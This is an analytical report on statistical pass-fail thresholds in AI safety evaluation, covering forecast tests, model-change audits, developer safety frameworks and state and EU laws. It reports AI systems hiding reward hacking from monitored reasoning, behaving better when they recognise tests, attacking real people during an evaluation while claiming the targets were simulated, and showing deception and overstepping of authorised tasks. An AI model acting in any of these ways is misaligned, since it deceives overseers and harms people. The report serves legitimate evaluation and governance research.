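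Williams and colleagues did not run a consistency test, so the calculations here are not theirs. Suppose a forecast is 50 cases per 100,000 replies and the true rate is 60, which is 20 percent higher. In 700,000 conversations, the forecast implies 350 cases, with a Poisson standard deviation of about 18.7. The evaluator would find about 420 cases, 3.7 standard deviations above the forecast, and would reject it. Yet a 20 percent error is smaller than most in the study and would change few release decisions.

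When the same test is applied to the published rates for GPT-5.4 at the two-sided 5 percent level, the simulation fails in 15 of the 20 categories, though self-harm is borderline. The previous-rate forecast also fails in 15, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method. It also gives the same result for a 9 percent error in one category and a 21-fold error in another.

In five of the simulation's 15 failures, the system misbehaved less often than predicted. For example, the forecast rate of needless requests for confirmation was 22.6 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 17.6. The forecast was wrong, but the error harmed nobody. If regulators penalised every significant discrepancy, they would penalise developers for finding and fixing problems after release.

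The test is also too strict for two reasons unrelated to the quality of the forecast. First, a forecast based on a sample has sampling error. The previous-rate forecasts rest on about 200,000 conversations, and a test that does not account for this error would fail a forecast about 35 percent of the time even if the rate had not changed between versions. Second, the true rates also vary. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more from week to week under one version than it did between versions. Some of the weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made to the system's instructions after release. A Poisson test with a fixed rate does not account for this variation, much as the Poisson tests in California did not account for how much earthquake counts vary between decades.

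A developer could pass by making vague forecasts. The 20 measured rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, so a forecast of "between 1 and 500 per 100,000" for every category would have been correct for all 20 without showing which categories had high rates and which had low ones.

### Why the researchers used baselines and ratios

Comparing forecasts with a baseline removes the reward for vagueness. The previous rate is already known, so a forecast is worth making only if it is more accurate. Fissler and colleagues proposed the same kind of comparison for banks, with a standard model as the benchmark.

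The researchers describe most errors as ratios because a rate that is five times too low matters in any category. Differences would hide this. The forecast for extremist content was off by only 3.3 per 100,000, but the true rate was 3.5 times the forecast. The forecast for concealed uncertainty was off by 92 per 100,000, which is a factor of 1.4. To avoid dividing by zero when a category has no cases, they replace a rate of K cases in N replies with

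(K + ½) / (N + 1).

Ratios do not suit formal testing, so the registered tests used the log score, which is proper. But the log score weights the categories very differently. If a forecast is r times the true rate θ, and θ is small, its expected penalty per reply exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about

θ (r − 1 − ln r).

The same ratio therefore costs 100 times as much in a category that is 100 times as common.

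Three categories largely explain the p-value of 0.66. Across 700,000 conversations, the simulation scored about 450 log-likelihood points lower than the previous rate. It lost about 700 points on fabricated facts and 400 on calculator hacking, and gained about 680 on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together made little difference. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have scored higher than the previous rate. A result that depends on so few categories can't show that the two methods are equally good or that the simulation is better.

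As with the earthquake forecasts, choosing a score means deciding what matters. A developer most worried about rare, severe harms would not want fabricated facts to decide the comparison, so it could weight each category by the severity of the harm, provided it set the weights before seeing the data.

### Finding the source of an error

A large discrepancy can still help explain why a forecast was wrong. Williams and colleagues investigated this by running a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own period of use. Since these conversations are of the same kind as those in real use, any gap between this simulation and real use must come from the simulated environment, such as tools that respond differently. Any gap between the two simulations must come from the older conversations used in the first.

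The environment was the main cause of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. Without it, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to sample replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

Tool use is still harder to simulate, because an AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and evaluators don't want an unreleased system to act on live data for a test. The researchers had another AI system imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent. They then showed an AI judge one real continuation and one simulated one. With a basic imitation, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator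 the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network access, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

Outsiders can run a much less accurate version of the forecast without needing the developer's permission. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, and the forecasts were right about which of two versions was better 64 percent of the time.

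The study's third registered hypothesis was that no unforecast kind of misbehaviour would occur more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5 percent. With up to ten such kinds, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent. The audit of real use found no new kinds. This is a failure-rate test like those in the previous section, and it does not share the earthquake problem. It assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that is one retrospective success, when the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the version in which it first appeared.

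### Detecting a change between versions

A regulator that has approved an AI system may want to know whether the version now on sale still behaves like the one it approved. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this that requires only the ability to send prompts to both versions.

The auditor gives each prompt to the approved version and the current one, and a scoring program rates both replies from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic they are. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, looks for any pattern that distinguishes the two versions. It then in effect bets on the next pair. The auditor's imaginary wealth W starts at 1, and after scores b and b′ it becomes

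W × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).

The auditor reports a change if W reaches 20. W is the same kind of running score as the e-processes used to stop failure-rate tests early, so the auditor can check it after every prompt and still limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent.

The tolerance is ε. The test measures the distance between two versions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network φ could achieve. If that distance is no more than ε, the wealth is multiplied on average by at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. In a simplified example where the network gains 5 percent on each prompt, the wealth reaches 20 after about 60 prompts with no tolerance and after about 105 with ε at 0.02. With ε at 0.05, the wealth shrinks, so the auditor never reports a change.

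Richter and colleagues tested three small open systems, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They removed each system's safety training in steps by training it on unsafe replies. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80 percent of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each system with itself, the test's false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. A standard test repeated after every batch gave false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3 percent) for each of two systems. Because these counts are so small, the theory is better evidence for the new test than this comparison.

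They also trained five versions of Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, such as translation and converting code to text. All five became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With a strict tolerance, the test detected all five changes. Detection became less likely as the tolerance approached the true size of the change, as it should.

Choosing the tolerance, ε, is the weak point. Drug regulators could ask doctors how much a patient's exposure to a drug may safely vary, but nobody has a medical or moral intuition about a neural network distance of 0.0038. Richter and colleagues took that value from the distance between Llama 3 and the same system with different randomness settings. The estimated distance also kept growing as they trained the network on more data, so the same ε can be stricter in one audit than in another.

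The translation experiments show how much the result depends on the choice of tolerance. The researchers set the tolerance equal to the change produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The examples barely helped a small version of Llama 3, so the tolerance was tight, and the test flagged another system, Aya, as different after only about 100 prompts because Aya translated much better. The examples raised a larger Llama 3's average score by about 50%, which made the tolerance much looser. A larger Aya also scored about 50% higher than this Llama 3 did without examples, but the test found no significant difference in up to 600 prompts.

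In the first of these results, an improvement triggered the alarm. As with any two-sided test for change, the distance doesn't show whether the change is for better or worse, so an alarm is a reason to evaluate the new version again rather than block it.

A system may have changed even if the test does not detect a change. The test's null hypothesis is that any change is within the tolerance, so scarce data make a larger change harder to detect, which benefits the supplier. The old test for generic drugs had the same problem. This test can also miss a change that affects very few prompts, such as one that switches off the system's safeguards when a prompt contains a hidden phrase, and it needs a scoring program that can recognise the behaviour.

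### When misbehaviour goes out of sight

An AI system, unlike an earthquake, can respond to the tests run on it, because developers use measurements of misbehaviour to train it. Training that aims to close the gap between permitted and observed behaviour can change the behaviour, or only what the evaluator observes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released system, that had put pressure on this written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking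 in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of hacking cases in which the system did not mention the hack rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the system kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the training pressure caused the system to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26 percent rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the system learned what earned rewards.

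If Google had required hacking-related language to fall by at least half, the run would have passed easily. An evaluator relying on that threshold would have concluded that the system had become much more honest about its work, when it was probably taking more shortcuts. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number of hacks it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

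A threshold on admitted hacks, instead of on words, could also have chosen the wrong version. If a system hacks on a share h of tasks and stays silent about a share s of those hacks, the evaluator sees

v = h (1 − s).

Suppose the early version hacked on 2 percent of tasks. With 11.2 percent of those hacks silent, its visible rate would be 1.78 percent. The later version would hack on 2.52 percent of tasks, but with 36.4 percent of those hacks silent, its visible rate would be only 1.60 percent. A limit of 1.7 percent on the visible rate would therefore fail the early version and pass the later one, even though it hacks more often, and more data would only make both results more certain.

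This is another case of unequal graders, but here the system's training caused the inequality. The binomial proof that a safer system always passes more often now holds only for what the evaluator can see, not for what the system does. Google could tell the difference only because it also measured the solutions themselves, separately from what the system wrote about them. Such a measure stays informative only while developers keep it out of training, since a system could learn to disguise its solutions too.

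### Systems that recognise a test

Test results can also differ from behaviour in real use if a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This can happen even if the system was not trained on the measurement.

Most conventional tests are recognisable as tests. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort records of the model's past behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. This measures how recognisable the tests are, but the model may not have recognised them at the time. The researchers also searched its written reasoning. In conventional tests of alignment, it reasoned about being monitored or graded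 in 62 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in real use.

Simulated conversations largely avoided the problem. Their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three of the study's measures. This may be the strongest argument for deployment simulation, even though its forecasts were no more accurate than the previous rate.

Running more trials does not correct for a system that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 percent of real conversations and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.1 percent of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. Its measured failure rate will be about 0.19 percent. If the limit is 0.5 percent, a test that allows up to 12 failures in 3,900 trials would pass a system exactly at the limit about 5 percent of the time. It would pass this system about 96 percent of the time, although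 the system's real failure rate is twice the limit.

To correct a test result, an evaluator needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises the test, and developers rarely publish that. In 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier systems was 32 to 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

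An AI system's belief that it is being tested may make its behaviour better or worse. During a test of hacking skills at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The system often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief seems to have made the behaviour worse, or at least to have given the system an excuse. But the system also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the system mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

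Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer systems did better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer systems may have had better training, or they may have recognised the evaluation. Both explanations predict the same low failure rate in the test but different behaviour in real use, so a developer can help to settle the question by publishing a forecast for real use and then checking it.

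Even that check could miss misbehaviour. For the nine categories outside forbidden content, OpenAI's graders read the system's written reasoning both before and after release. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a new version stopped writing down its intentions, the graders would miss the same misbehaviour in the simulation and in real use. The predicted and observed rates would both fall, so the forecast would still look accurate.

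## What AI safety frameworks and laws now require

Developers' and governments' rules for advanced AI contain many thresholds but very few error rates. Most of the thresholds come from *safety frameworks*, in which a developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the precautions it will take if a system has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these voluntary documents were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Developers' early choices about what to test and what counts as failing have therefore influenced the law.

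### Anthropic's move from fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern biological and chemical weapons. A system reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The third threshold concerns systems in a position to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth concerns systems that could automate research.

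Only the research threshold has numbers. Anthropic considers it crossed if its systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase.

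Once a system crosses a threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it is less clear who bears the burden when there is doubt about whether the system has crossed the threshold. From 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a system was far enough below each threshold. Under version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic discusses in regular Risk Reports whether it believes a system has crossed a threshold, which does not settle what happens in a doubtful case.

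The consequences of failing have also changed. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its systems reached the next level. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a system over the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

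Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies posing similar risks. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a system has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic has cut important information from the public report.

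The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy was much more precise. It included fixed tests, an evaluation every three months and a "6x buffer", a margin meant to keep a system below the threshold even after a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found after a year. One round of evaluations was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a system, which makes false acceptance more likely. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

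Anthropic responded by making the policy more flexible. It extended the interval to six months, dropped the sixfold figure and replaced the fixed tests with a general case for safety. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but the lapses, such as the three-day delay, were visible only because the original policy made precise promises, including a deadline.

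### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates dangerous capabilities as "high" or "critical". Before the April 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk system with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk system if a rival had already released a similar one. Whether a system passes can therefore depend on a rival's releases as well as its own test results.

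*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the revision, praised the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. It also objected that the framework was a weak commitment because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance. A promise that safeguards are sufficient means little unless the developer says how sure it must be and how much remaining risk it accepts.

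In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements. The second document has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below each "critical capability level". This leaves a buffer for progress between rounds of tests. If a system reaches a critical level, the company prepares a safety case before release. The buffer works like the safety margin that Anthropic dropped, but the framework does not fix its size.

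### What the law adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the system has reached. The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for tests that understate the system's abilities, later improvements and safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the system.

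The Code puts the burden of proof on the developer but does not specify the size of the margin. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate systems itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American state laws mainly require disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

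New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, with the audits starting in 2028.

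| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Burden of proof | Error rate or margin | What a fail triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic | On the developer once a system is over; unclear before | None; dropped the 6x buffer in 2024 | Stronger safeguards, and delay in some cases |
| OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI | Company leaders judge the evidence | None | Safeguards before release |
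| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Safety case at critical levels | Buffer of no fixed size | Response plan and safeguards |
| EU Code | Developer, within EU criteria | On the developer | Margin required, size left open | Risk reduction, restriction or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | Developer | State must prove a breach | None | Civil penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | State must prove a breach | None | Fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
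| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Outside auditors check each year from 2028 | None | Depends on the breach |

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks shares a weakness with consistency tests, because the party being tested sets the standard it must meet. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any system that fails more than 12 of 1,950 trials, and another promises to withhold any system without a strong safety argument. A regulator could easily prove that the first developer had broken its promise, but would struggle to prove that the second had. The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, just as the backtest gave Canadian banks a reason to overstate their risk. Audits help only if the auditor can check the quality of the standard as well as compliance with it. The EU's demand for measurable tiers should limit the problem if regulators enforce it.

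### A fail because nobody could rule out the danger

Anthropic reversed the burden of proof when it decided in May 2025 to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to deploy systems capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people seeking biological or similar weapons. It therefore released the system under the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, without having shown that they were necessary.

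The published evidence came from several kinds of test. In *uplift trials*, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the system's help. Experts also tried to get dangerous information from the system, and it answered virology questions, designed DNA that might evade screening and did short computational biology tasks.

To compute an error rate, an outsider would need to know what size of effect counted as too large in each test, how much results varied, and how Anthropic combined the results into one verdict. The last is the main obstacle because the policy required a general case for safety instead of a formula, so an outsider could at best study one test at a time.

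A hypothetical uplift trial shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the company clears a system only if the trial rules out, at the 5 percent level, an uplift of 20 points or more.

| True uplift | Cleared with 10 people per group | Cleared with 40 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | over 99% |
| 10 points | 27% | 72% |
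| 20 points | 5% | 5% |

With small groups, "we could not rule it out" is a likely result even for a system that gives no help. The result still matters, but a fail depends as much on the size of the trial as on the danger.

Opus 4 went on sale despite the fail. ASL-3 protections include automated filters for dangerous requests, extra security for the system's files, and controlled exemptions for trusted users. Filters sometimes block legitimate work, and security costs money, but a false rejection that leads to these safeguards is a much smaller loss than one that cancels a release. It was therefore reasonable to trigger the safeguards on weak evidence.

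### The biology thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic has since resolved doubt in opposite ways at its two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the system above CB-1 but not CB-2. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it is hard to be fully confident whether any system passes CB-1, so it "conservatively" treats its leading systems as if they do. It concluded that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, citing weaknesses that experts had found.

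The experts reported that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that non-specialists did not notice. These findings matter for CB-2 because a system that misleads a team cannot replace the expert the team lacks. But Anthropic does not publish a rule for how much the system would have to improve.

Even so, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as its Fable systems, restricting access to research that could be used for good or harm. In practice, this creates a middle zone, like Basel's amber zone, and limits the harm if the CB-2 verdict is wrong. The safeguards already cover part of Anthropic's plan for a system over CB-2, which is to protect against a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The company's recommendations for the industry go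 further and include security that can resist even well-resourced attackers.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more figures are available. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from exercises in which teams used the system on difficult scientific tasks:

- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
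- In a task on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the system. In a task on rare earths, 14 of 16 said so.

If the participants were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the last two figures would run from about 54 to 96 percent and from 62 to 98 percent. But the participants were guessing how they would have done without the system, so a comparison group would give better evidence. Judging by the feasibility score, the system was still well short of replacing an expert, but the estimate of working days suggests its help had become much more valuable.

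Neither error rate for the CB-2 verdict can be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic has not said what result would have changed the verdict. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2, but complains that the company gathers data and then decides by "vibes". He wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

He also doubts that the method will detect the crossing in advance, since each new system is only moderately better than the last. Comparing each system mainly with its predecessor makes a missed crossing more likely. If every generation is 10 percent more capable and evaluators react only to jumps of 20 percent, capability can rise 61 percent over five generations without any reaction. A fixed threshold would keep that drift from going unnoticed.

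Anthropic also clears smaller systems by comparing them with more capable ones. It inferred that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were below CB-2 because more capable systems were also below it. This is sensible if the ranking holds for every relevant skill, but in one part of a test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It was worse at using those predictions to design new sequences, and at long research tasks.

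### When the threshold has a number

Anthropic thinks a system able to replace its researchers would score 85 percent on an internal test based on engineering problems its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even if the test contained only 20 independent problems, a system with a true success rate of 85 percent would solve 11 or fewer about once in 750 tries. The larger uncertainties are whether 85 percent is the right threshold and whether the test drew out the system's full ability.

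Anthropic also reported that outside testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was consistent with its assessment. METR (2026) had access for ten business days, ran five tasks, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Being consistent with the company's assessment is a much weaker result than confirming it, because the same findings may also fit other assessments.

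The other version of the threshold is a doubled rate of progress. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2 was below it, citing METR's estimate that AI was making research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to three times. If the limit were a twofold speed-up, the outcome would depend on whether someone had to prove that the model was below the limit or that it was above it.

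The comparison is not exact, because faster research does not necessarily double the growth in capabilities. In July 2026, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress by the same amount. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic had also revised the definition in April, so outsiders following the trend first need to check that successive verdicts used the same standard.

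### A shelved release

OpenAI gave up much more in its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the system, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the system had fallen short of company standards in tests of *alignment*, or whether a system behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

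Those accounts contain no failure rates, limits or numbers of trials, so an outsider cannot calculate from them how often the tests would fail an acceptable system or pass an unacceptable one. Developers usually publish detailed results when they release a system, so a fail tends to leave less public evidence than a pass. If a system is shelved, nobody can check the test result against real use.

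The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of test results. It also shows that thresholds other than the published ones matter, since alignment was not one of the three tracked capabilities in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Testing one version after another raises the chance that an unacceptable one passes by luck, just as testing many capabilities does. A pass after several failures is therefore more convincing if the developer can explain what it fixed.

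### Missing uncertainty and the case for judgement

Developers report uncertainty for some tests. Anthropic notes that automated attackers succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5 against Opus 5, a difference it calls indistinguishable from noise. A simple significance test supports this, with a p-value of about 0.45. But Anthropic's summary also gives overall capability index scores of 167.93 for Sonnet 5.5 and 169.12 for Opus 5.5 with no margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether the 1.19-point gap is meaningful. The missing margin matters more than the noise in an attack test because the company cites the index when it decides whether a system has crossed the research threshold.

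The main defence of these thresholds is that they call for expert judgement and are not statistical verdicts. No single test covers everything a weapons developer would need to do, and a system could pass a fixed set of tests while being dangerous in a way nobody anticipated. Anthropic also argues that the science of evaluation is too immature to predict exactly how large a buffer a developer needs. A precise error rate would be falsely reassuring if the test measured the wrong thing.

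This is a good argument against letting one score decide, but it doesn't justify withholding the uncertainty. Experts also make false acceptances and false rejections, and without published numbers, readers can't tell how often. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out an earlier version of its research threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

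Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how difficult it is to combine judgements. The company concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each argument cut the odds by a factor of three. Together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81 if they were independent, but might not cut them at all if they all depended on the same mistaken assumption. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its systems may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would be one such mistake.

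### Official guidance on statistics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to publish voluntary guidance on statistics in AI testing. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a NIST draft from January 2026, advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty and limit their claims to what a test can support.

A NIST report from the following month, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the particular questions in a test from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. If a system answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 90 percent. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, its accuracy on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 94 percent. A developer with a pass mark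 of 88 percent could report a pass without having shown that the system would reach 88 percent on the whole set.

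## How pass-fail thresholds should be set

Most rules for AI developers leave out the numbers an outsider would need to check a verdict. A regulator can supply them in seven steps. The order matters because the regulator has to decide what the test should establish before choosing a limit, and choose a limit before choosing an error rate.

Suppose a company is about to release a chat service that will handle 10 million conversations a month. The company forecasts that the system will give dangerously wrong advice about medicines in 50 of every 100,000 conversations, and past cases suggest that one in 1,000 of these incidents puts someone in hospital.

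### Name the claim

The decision to release a system depends on whether it is safe enough, so the evaluation should test whether its incident rate is below some limit. Whether the company's forecast was accurate is a separate question, which matters if the regulator plans to rely on the company's forecasts for later versions.

Tests of dangerous capabilities need an extra step, because a capability is not itself a harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators justify the claim that reaching a given capability level would make a particular threat more likely. It then recommends testing at that level and within a margin of it, so that evaluators can notice when a system is approaching it.

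The claim should also define a trial and a failure. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the rates the test should detect and the decision rule before anyone decides on release.

### Set the tolerance in units of harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose that developers state thresholds for misuse as expected harm:

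expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

The same formula works for accidents. At the forecast rate, the chat service would have 5,000 incidents a month, which would send about five people to hospital. If the regulator accepts at most ten hospitalizations a month, the limit is 100 incidents per 100,000 conversations, twice the forecast. If use of the service doubled, the limit would have to fall to 50, because the same rate would harm twice as many people.

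A tolerance that isn't tied to harm can be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether the software around an AI model changes its scores on safety benchmarks. It used a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference its authors thought could affect a deployment decision. One kind of software had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.017) that was still within the tolerance. But a 2-point drop doubles the number of failures for a system that behaves safely 98 percent of the time, and raises it by only a fifteenth for one that does so 70 percent of the time. The paper acknowledges this problem and reports each benchmark separately.

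Estimates of harm can be very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues calculated how far a developer would have to restrict access to a system as capable at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview to keep the extra expected harm below $1 billion a year. They found that the developer would have to limit exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under open public access. That figure depends on an estimate that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The limit would be about 7.5 percent at the low end of that interval and 0.75 percent at the high end. The other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

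When the estimate is this rough, a safety margin can help. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest acting at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes severe. For biological and similar weapons, their example is a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They also advise setting some thresholds without counting on safeguards, which attackers can often get around. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds, which is sensible if the alternative is to wait for data that may arrive only after a disaster.

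Regulators can set very demanding limits. In aviation, a standard cited by Levy and Perl allows a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority set the limit for AI too, which would stop a developer from settling a question of values inside a technical report.

### Decide who has to prove what

The regulator must next decide what happens if the data are inconclusive. Nolde and Ziegel call it "anti-conservative" to treat a bank's model as adequate whenever a test fails to reject it. A model can be wrong in so many ways that nobody can guarantee the test would detect the error. But naming a tolerance lets the tester calculate the test's power to detect an error of that size.

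*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that the firm should bear the burden of proof when a regulator audits prices set by algorithms, and proposes an equivalence test of the disparity between groups.

The choice can change whether a forecast passes or fails. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the company's forecast of 50 was right to within a factor of two, meaning the true rate is between 25 and 100. The table shows two possible sets of data.

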